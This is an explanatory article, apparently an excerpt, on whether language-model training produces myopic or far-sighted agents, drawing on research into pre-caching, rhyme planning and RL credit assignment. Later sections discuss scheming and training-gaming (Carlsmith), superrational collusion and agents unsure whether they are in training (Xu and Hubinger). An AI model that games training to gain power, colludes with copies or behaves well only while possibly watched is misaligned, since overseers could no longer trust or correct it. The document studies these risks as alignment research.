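In a forward pass, a language model takes the beginning of a text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 60% and "sofa" 10% after "The cat sat on the". Its loss is 0.51 if the text continues with "mat" and 2.30 if it continues with "sofa". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower the average loss.

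After each prediction, the training program adds the real token to the context, whatever probability the model gave it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If we treat a prediction as an action, it has no effect on the next state. As with the umbrella seller, future rewards cancel out when we compare predictions, so the best prediction for this token is also the best in the long run.

The loss also rewards honest probabilities. If p(x) is the true probability of token x and q(x) is the model's, the expected loss is

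$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is 0 if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by giving the true probabilities. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The same holds for longer stretches of text, because the loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its tokens:

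$$-\ln q(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The true next-token probabilities minimise the expected loss on both the current token and later ones, so an ideal predictor has no reason to accept a worse prediction now to get better ones later.

Steering the text towards something easier to predict doesn't lower a model's loss either. Suppose half of all texts continue with A, after which the next token is certain, and half with B, after which eight tokens are equally likely. An accurate model gives A and B 50% each. Its expected loss is 0.69 at the first token and 1.04 at the second, or 1.73 in total. A model that gives A 90% has an expected loss of 1.20 at the first token. Its loss at the second is still 1.04, because half of the texts contain B, so the total rises to 2.24.

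This would change if the model wrote the texts itself and received a reward for predicting them well. It could then always write A and avoid the hard cases.

### Three ways to ignore the future

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay from 2023, distinguishes three properties that people call myopia:

| Property | Meaning | Does pretraining favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model doesn't think about the future | No, because thinking ahead can improve the next prediction |
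| Value myopia | The model gives weight only to the accuracy of its next prediction | No, because later losses shape earlier calculations |
| Consequence-blindness | The model ignores any effect its output will have | Yes, as long as the training text doesn't depend on its output |

Cognitive myopia is close to what *Open Problems with Myopia* calls myopic cognition. Pretraining works against it because the next token often depends on what comes later. In the essay's chess example, predicting a good player's next move may require working out the opponent's replies. A comment under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives a smaller example. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model should answer "An astronomer". To choose "An" instead of "A", it has to predict that the following word begins with a vowel. In both examples, looking ahead lowers the loss on the next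 token, so a purely one-step objective rewards it.

Consequence-blindness follows from assuming that the training text is fixed, but the essay warns that this assumption weakens when models learn from text that language models wrote. A model may then have to predict something correlated with its own behaviour, and it isn't clear what training would favour. The essay also reports that larger models often come to treat the text they are continuing as a language model's output. One reader doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Others replied that they had seen the same thing, but gave no data.

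### How later losses shape earlier calculations

The network's internal structure explains why pretraining doesn't favour value myopia. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, calculates a list of numbers called a hidden state at each position in the text, in every layer. An operation called attention lets later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. Although the prediction at one position can't change the text, the hidden state there can therefore change later predictions.

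Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the total loss, and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The gradient gives that direction. Imagine that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the parameters, and let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as

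$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j .$$

The terms with j = i change the calculations at position i to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with j > i change them to improve later predictions. Every later loss counts fully, so for hidden states pretraining is a many-step problem with γ = 1 up to the end of the training sequence. A hidden state resembles the café's advert, which costs money today and earns money later.

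*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The location becomes useful only if the text mentions it later.

A comment on the essay uses a toy model to separate the two cases. One component, f, interprets the input. Two others use this interpretation to predict tokens, g₁ the first and g₂ the second. Suppose the input is a number x, the first token is the xth Fibonacci number, and the second is the next Fibonacci number, which g₂ is too small to calculate by itself. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, so that g₂ could add 34 to 55. Training won't produce this trick, because it adjusts g₁ only for the first prediction, and g₂ receives the true first token instead of g₁'s output.

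However, training adjusts f for both predictions. If f is too small to support both perfectly, training will reduce accuracy on the first token whenever this increases accuracy on the second by more. This trade-off would not arise if f had unlimited capacity.

### The myopia gap

Researchers had already found that they could partly predict later tokens from a model's hidden states. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. In pre-caching, the model calculates something because it may help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the present one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that most improve the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

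To tell these apart, they train a myopic model by removing the terms with j > i from the gradient. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer adapts those states to later needs. Formally, parameters θ̃ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

Here the parameters used at earlier positions stay fixed, and only those at the position making the prediction vary. The myopia gap is the lowest loss such a model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. If the gap is close to 0, breadcrumbs are enough. A large gap means good predictions require pre-caching.

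Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic parameters, but the proof assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. In practice, they estimate the gap between ordinary and myopic training by comparing a run of each.

Their first task is designed so that pre-caching helps. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a marker, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is x if the marker is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if it is 1. A two-layer network can solve this by calculating sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, before it is needed, and adding up the stored values later. Without stored values, it has to calculate all ten sines in one layer.

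| Probability p | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with myopic training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | about 170 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | about 340 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | about 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | about 11 |

The losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. At p = 1, the myopic model's loss of 1.26 is no better than that of a program that always answers 0. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine, but the ordinary model still calculated it in advance. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a hidden state. They found the sine of the current number in the first layer's output.

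Multiplication experiments gave similar evidence. When Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten, the ordinary model became more accurate and the myopic model became less accurate. The extra zeros contain no information, but they give the ordinary model more forward passes to prepare its answer.

### The gap in ordinary text

For ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means that the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower on (geometric) average. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context.

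They also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. A second network used the ordinary model's stored states but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so in a model of this size there is little conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones.

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between the two grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

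The Pythia comparison started from models that had already been pretrained in the ordinary way. The myopic versions therefore began with hidden states shaped by losses at later positions, which may have made the gap look smaller. Some of the gap may also come from the disruption of switching training methods partway. The trend is credible because it appears in both sets of experiments, but the exact size of the gap at 2.8 billion parameters is uncertain. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, so the test couldn't measure preparation over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

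The gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times GPT-2's, even though the models are much smaller. The myopic models still represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a token's position in the story.

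Rofin and colleagues identify circuit sharing as a third reason why a hidden state may contain information that the next prediction doesn't need. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if a calculation is useful at position 50, the network may also carry it out at position 10, even though nothing in training rewarded it for doing so there.

They tested the idea on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. The network still represented these squares, though less accurately than the others. The training signal from the next prediction had no measurable effect on how it represented them, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped.

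Rofin and colleagues searched the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for features that affect later predictions much more than the next one. These features were less useful than others for reading later tokens from the hidden state. The researchers take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. At the least, it means that being able to read a later word from a hidden state isn't good evidence that the model computed that information for the later prediction.

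### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a more direct test, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment. According to its summary for general readers, its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To study how it did this, they approximated part of the network with 30 million features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

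When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and chose different words leading up to it. When they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, intervening at any position other than the line break had no effect. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

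*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the later word. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", that isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

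They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" helped cause this choice, since switching such features off made "an" less likely. Amplifying such features corrected many errors in the models that had chosen wrongly.

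Couplets gave weaker results. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the new rhyme was no more likely after the middle of the new line than after the middle of the original line, so there was little sign of backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning universal after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the hidden state at the end of the first line of a couplet altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the last word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance,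 which suggests that the rest of the second line had prepared for it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues show that lines written for a rhyme tend to lead towards it. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test, in which forcing a change of rhyme should produce a line that suits the new rhyme better than the old line did.

Models also differ in where they store the rhyme they use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. Almost no lines switched in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which rely on the last word of the first line instead.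 Both models are larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

In the smallest models, the hidden state at the line break seems to have very little effect on the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. A word injected at the line break became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the entire hidden state there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not as a refutation.

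The experiments show that some language models choose a word in advance and write towards it, so those models aren't cognitively myopic. But the experiments don't show that the models make the next prediction worse to improve later ones. Poets usually choose the middle of a line with the rhyme in mind, so a model that guesses the rhyme first will predict the middle better. Next-token loss therefore rewards this kind of planning at every word of the line.

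### Where next-token training looks ahead too little

Next-token training can also fail to teach planning when a task needs it. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) designed a simple planning task that networks failed to learn with teacher forcing. They present preliminary evidence that training on several future tokens at once solves the problem. In the talk *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan reports similar failures on small tasks that require far-sighted choices and calls the standard approach "fundamentally myopic".

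This use of "myopic" concerns what a model learns in practice. In a planning task, the true next-token probabilities depend on the whole plan, and an ideal predictor would still get them right. But under teacher forcing, a real network can often lower the loss through shortcuts, without learning to plan.

How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied small models trained on artificial tasks. In models trained to produce text from a grammar, the calculations before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens. In models trained to find a path, those calculations also contained a lot of information about much later tokens.

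A model with limited capacity can lose next-token accuracy when it looks further ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) adds an objective that trains a model to anticipate later tokens, and measures how much next-token accuracy is lost for each gain in anticipation. At the scale tested, more anticipation eventually made next-token predictions worse. The accuracy lost per gain varied by a factor of about a hundred between methods, so it depends on the method as well as the size of the model. The trade-off is the same as in the toy model, where f had to support two predictions.

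### When the model writes its own context

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a reward for it. Each token the model writes now becomes context for later ones and can change them, so the argument for treating each prediction as a one-step action no longer applies.

The simplest case has one prompt x, one answer y and one reward R(x, y) for the whole answer. If the step is an answer, this is a contextual bandit, and the model makes a single choice. If the step is a token, the same training is a many-step problem in which every reward before the last token is 0. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

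$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

so with γ = 1 both descriptions have the same expected reward and the same best policy. The basic training rule is the same too. It follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big],$$

which credits every token with the reward for the whole answer.

Suppose an answer consists of two tokens, each of which is A or B. The answer AB gets a reward of 1, AA gets 0, and both answers that start with B get 0.6. AB is the best of the four answers, and a model that chooses one token at a time should still write it, because starting with A can lead to a reward of 1 and starting with B only to 0.6. The same model is therefore a one-step agent if a step is a whole answer, but a far-sighted agent if a step is a token. An agent that compared only the immediate rewards of single tokens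 would have no preference at the first token, because neither option gives an immediate reward.

Even when the best policy is the same, training may not find it immediately. If the model at first chooses the second token at random, answers that start with A earn 0.5 on average and answers that start with B earn 0.6, so training favours B at first. It switches to A only if the model learns to follow A with B more than 60% of the time.

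The two descriptions can also imply different preferences if γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 100-token answer is worth 0.37 at the first token, while the same reward after 500 tokens is worth about 0.007. An agent that discounts like this prefers a short answer even when a long one is much more likely to be correct. An agent that chooses between whole answers has no such preference unless the reward depends on length.

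### Long tasks with tools

A coding assistant may read files, edit them, run tests and correct its mistakes before it receives any reward. Each command changes the files and determines what the model sees next. An episode of 40 commands with 300 tokens each has 12,000 steps if each token is a step and 40 if each command is a step, so it is a many-step problem either way. The episode can be described as a single step only if a complete plan for every possible response from the tools counts as one action, and such a plan is a policy.

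In such training, the reward at the end can reinforce an early command because it helped much later. For example, a note that the model writes in its second command may prevent a mistake in its thirtieth. Pretraining can improve hidden states because they help later predictions, but it never rewards a model for writing a token that makes later work easier.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may also increase the pressure to plan inside the network. In pretraining, a model that predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalised once, and teacher forcing then supplies "an". When a model generates the text itself, it has to continue from its mistake. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions, but this doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

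Developers of frontier systems generally disclose the outline of their training but not the details. In 2023, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* described imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant approach. DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of its R1 model in 2025. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer received the same credit, so the problem had one step if a step is a whole answer, but many if a step is a token. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models when and how to use tools, which suggests training over several steps under either definition. It didn't publish the episode lengths or the discount factor, so outsiders can't calculate those models' effective training horizon.

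## Why one-step training may produce an agent that looks further

A developer who knows exactly which rewards influence training may still not know how far ahead the trained agent looks. The agent may acquire a goal that extends beyond the last reward that counts in training. Or it may care only about the present but still have a reason to act as a far-sighted agent would. It is also not always obvious which rewards count in training.

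### Where training stops counting

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The answer depends partly on how far ahead training pushes a system to look. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith therefore separates two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is the unit developers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and they give a reward when it ends. The incentivised episode is the period after an action in which its consequences can still affect how training changes the model. If training runs from the start of January to the start of July, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because events after training can't influence adjustments already made.

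The period that developers call an episode often matches the period over which training pushes the agent to maximize reward, but not always. Someone who treated each next-token prediction as an episode would misjudge pretraining, where the losses on later tokens also shape the calculations at earlier ones. Carlsmith's main test case resembles the button example. Each day, an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. Even if developers call each day an episode, training may not push the agent to take the 1.

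With the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it does. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. Let p be the probability of giving, and let h be what the agent inherited from the day before, either 0 or 10. Giving then earns h and taking earns h + 1. If a single parameter sets p through the usual S-shaped function, the expected push on that parameter is proportional to

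$$p(1-p)\big[h-(h+1)\big] = -p(1-p).$$

The inheritance h cancels, so on average training favours taking the 1 after good and bad days alike. Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly high reward on a good day might reinforce the generous policy that had led to it. A single update can do that if the agent happens to give on a good day, but if the agent had taken instead, the update would have reinforced taking by slightly more than it reinforced giving.

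Carlsmith compares such an algorithm to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Today's action didn't cause today's inheritance, so the inheritance doesn't count in the action's favour.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has warned against equating myopia, a property of the agent, with independence between episodes, a property of the environment. When nothing an agent does in one episode affects another, even a far-sighted agent behaves like a myopic one, as the patient baker did. Demski's example is a system that makes a series of predictions. Its early predictions may influence later events, so the episodes aren't independent, but its designers may still want each prediction to be as accurate as possible, rather than have the system make a false prediction now so that later events become easier to predict.

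### A prisoner's dilemma with one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built tiny problems in which a learner can give up reward now for more reward later. They wanted to know which learning methods would do so despite a discount factor of 0. In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, which it can't see. The rewards are:

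| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. It is therefore worth γ − ½ more than defecting, so an agent with γ above ½ should cooperate, while a one-step agent should defect. Krueger and colleagues count a method as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects.

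The plain policy-gradient method, with γ = 0, passed. Defecting gives ½ more reward in both rows of the table, so the reward inherited from the previous step cancels, as it did in Carlsmith's case.

Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies from the best 20%. Each learner still ignored later rewards, and the rewards were the same as before. Yet populations with many learners and short intervals often ended up cooperating. The largest populations had 1,000 learners.

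One reason is that the outer layer compares policies after they have run for several steps. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. At the end of an interval, the cooperator therefore looks better, even though defecting at that step would have earned more.

Cooperation also persisted when selection happened at every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. In their worked example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns ½, and the algorithm replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the original defector earns −½, the lowest reward in the group, so the algorithm overwrites it.

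To separate the two explanations, they tried methods that had only one of these features. An outer layer that added up rewards over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. The other method was Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer layer. It keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average, but chooses at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

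In the failing runs, cooperating and defecting each earned about −0.07 on average. Defecting earns ½ after cooperation and −½ after defection, so about 43% of defections followed cooperation. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so about 93% of cooperations followed another cooperation. The agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, which implies that it cooperated about 86% of the time. Krueger and colleagues report 80–90%. The two actions looked equally good because the agent mostly cooperated on good days, which follow cooperation, and often defected on bad ones.

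This failure occurred only after an unusual start. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and losing ½, and set its initial "previous choice" to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. But once it had learned to cooperate, it kept cooperating, even when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 theorem by Bell and colleagues about problems where rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. If a learner that estimates action values converges to a policy in such a problem, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning it still looks best to an agent that knows it is following it. Steady cooperation at γ = 0 isn't ratifiable, because an agent that knows it cooperates can gain ½ by defecting. Consistent with this,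 the agent in the failing runs never settled on cooperation but kept switching between two actions with nearly equal averages.

A second test used prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but it made the other number easier to predict at the next step by removing all its variation. The learner again did not learn to do this with ordinary gradient descent, but it often did with population-based training.

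Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner faces the effects of each choice. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without an outer layer. No Q-learning run produced cooperation most of the time, though cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

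The remedy did not work in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users returned more often when the top article interested them more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the effect on users into the simulation, so the result shows that a second layer of selection can amplify such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real services.

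Ordinary AI development also has something like a second layer, because researchers try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith thinks this is weak enough to ignore next to gradient descent. That seems reasonable when researchers compare a handful of finished models, but less so when an automated search copies the winners many times during a run.

### Goals that outlast the episode

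Even if the incentivised episode is short, with no outer layer and no misleading correlations, the trained agent may still care about what happens afterwards. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same actions in training, the rewards don't favour the shorter one. Evolution is a loose precedent. It can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, but some people care about those effects.

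Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals without a time limit. A model that learns to solve maths problems may just want the problem solved, and a five-minute limit per attempt doesn't make it indifferent to a solution in the sixth minute. A model may also measure time in tokens, clicks or simulated steps, while an incentivised episode lasts for a period of calendar time. Training with a budget of 100 clicks teaches the model to be quick but doesn't determine whether it cares about next year. Finally, a model may start with a tangle of habits and impulses and later work out what it "really" wants. Carlsmith is wary of this argument because people who reflect on their goals often still choose short-term ones.

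However, training works against a long-term goal whenever the goal makes the model give up reward within the episode. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century, it gets no reward, and training pushes against whatever produced the letter. Similarly, when an agent that cares about later episodes leaves the button alone, it gives up a reward of 1 in the present episode, so training makes it more likely to press it.

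How strongly training selects against long-term goals therefore depends on how often they lower the model's reward. When episodes are independent, the model can't give up reward now to get more later, so long-term goals lower its reward only through the effort it wastes on distant matters. Carlsmith suggests adding such trades on purpose, by giving the model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and training it not to wait. He leaves open whether this would be thorough enough, because training may have slack, his term for tolerating some loss of reward.

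The method also becomes less reliable once the model has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works. A model that wants coins for all time may then take the coins now, because it expects training to change its goal if it waits. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming, and he calls a model a schemer if it does this to gain power for itself or other AI systems. A schemer loses little reward by having a long-term goal, since that goal motivates it to score well.

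Training might create long-term goals because they lead to training-gaming, which can raise reward. Suppose a model is curious only about things within the episode, and this curiosity lowers its reward. If its curiosity extended into the distant future, it might start training-gaming to protect that curiosity, and its reward would rise. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward by itself, and curiosity that reached only slightly further ahead might not lead to any training-gaming. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about small steps are unreliable when a model has so many parameters. It is easier to imagine a weak long-term drive appearing by accident and training then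 strengthening it because it happens to motivate good performance.

Approval rewards can also favour a long-term goal directly. If an overseer is good at judging which decisions will raise a company's profit over many years, an agent may earn the most approval by aiming at long-term profit. Carlsmith still counts that goal as reaching beyond the episode, because only the overseer's forecast influences training, not the profit itself.

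These are all arguments about what training could produce. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning methods pick up an incentive from later steps, but their agents had either one adjustable number or two running averages and were too simple to have goals in Carlsmith's sense.

### Refraining without caring about the future

In the version with separate episodes, pressing the button gives 1 in this episode and takes 10 from the next. Even an agent that values only the present episode may not press it, though pressing seems the obvious choice. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes reasoning that might lead such an agent not to press.

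The agent may notice that an earlier agent faced the same choice and reasons the same way. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the agent's reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and its reward is 0. Refraining is better by 9, even though the agent gives no weight to its successor. Game theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

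The correlation doesn't need to be perfect. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed, given that this agent presses, and q the same probability given that it refrains. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{press}] = 1-10p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{refrain}] = -10q,$$

so refraining is better whenever p − q is more than 0.1. The very first agent has no predecessor and loses 1 by refraining. But an agent that doesn't know whether it is the first, and is sure that any predecessor chose as it does, should still refrain unless it is more than 90% likely to be first.

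Whether this argument works depends on the agent's decision theory, its rule for turning beliefs into choices:

- Evidential decision theory accepts it. It values an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action, and pressing is bad news about the predecessor.
- Causal decision theory rejects it. The predecessor has already chosen, and whatever it did, pressing adds 1.
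- Functional and updateless decision theory accept it. They treat the agent as choosing the output of a procedure, or a whole policy, that its predecessor shares.

The theories in the first and third groups imply different choices if the agent can see whether a bill is due. Its own choice then gives it no new evidence about its predecessor, so p equals q and pressing is the better choice under evidential decision theory. An updateless agent still compares policies, so it refrains, because always refraining gives it 0 instead of −9.

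The standard test of these theories is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a small sum beside the box. Causal decision theory says to take both, because the box is already full or empty. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned to maximise expected utility, which it contrasts with causal decision theory. An agent that learns from averages can't distinguish a reward that its action caused from one that tends to accompany the action. The Q-learning agents cooperated for the same reason.

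Policy-gradient training, however, makes an agent less likely to refrain for superrational reasons, because refraining in an episode that counts towards training earns it 1 less than it could have earned. A later comment on the essay concludes that current methods teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas, as long as training includes similar ones, and that selection among whole policies could teach them to collude. Krueger and colleagues' findings match both parts of this conclusion. It doesn't cover an agent that first meets such a dilemma after training.

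### Doubting which moment it is

Xu and Hubinger's other argument relies on the agent not knowing which step it is at, so it doesn't require a predecessor that reasons the same way. Suppose a press of the button instead takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. If the agent is past that step, its own press harms it. If the probability of this is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so the agent shouldn't press if p is above 10%. If it is equally likely to be at any of 2,000 steps, p is 50% and a press is worth −4.

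Causal decision theory does not prevent this, because the press might cause the agent's own loss. Any theory that maximises expected reward recommends the same action, provided that the agent accounts for its uncertainty about its position.

Xu and Hubinger give a simpler case with two myopic players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice receives the reward for Bob's choice and Bob receives the reward for Alice's. If their choices differ, each player then expects 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperating is therefore better whether the other player cooperates (1 versus 0.5) or defects (0.5 versus −1). Any swap probability above one third makes cooperation best in both cases.

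The corresponding worry about AI systems is that a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may behave well in both because misbehaviour might be penalised now, even if it doesn't care about the future. The comment predicting that training will teach defection describes this uncertainty as a remaining concern, since an uncertain agent may choose the behaviour that training rewards anyway.

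### Cutting the links to other agents

Xu and Hubinger suggest that these problems arise because the agent is "too smart", and describe how an agent with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory would behave. It would always defect against copies of itself, cheat on any deal with agents it can't contact, never doubt who it is, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because causal agents do worse in many dilemmas than agents that use functional or updateless decision theory, and so have a reason to rewrite themselves.

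The requirement that the agent never doubt its identity also needs care because, as one reader pointed out, an agent can be certain of its identity and still believe that it lives in a simulation. To rule this out, the agent would need a quite specific belief, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged those humans. The reader doubted that anyone can yet instil beliefs so precisely.

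Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a more exact remedy, lonely causal decision theory, in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The agent starts with a causal model, a diagram of the kind used to analyse MONA. Before choosing, it finds every path from its own decision to another decision, whether made by a person, another program or itself at a later time. It cuts the last arrow in each path and assumes instead that the other decision-makers respond to some fixed guess about what it will do. It can still learn an accurate model of the world, because it makes the cuts only when choosing.

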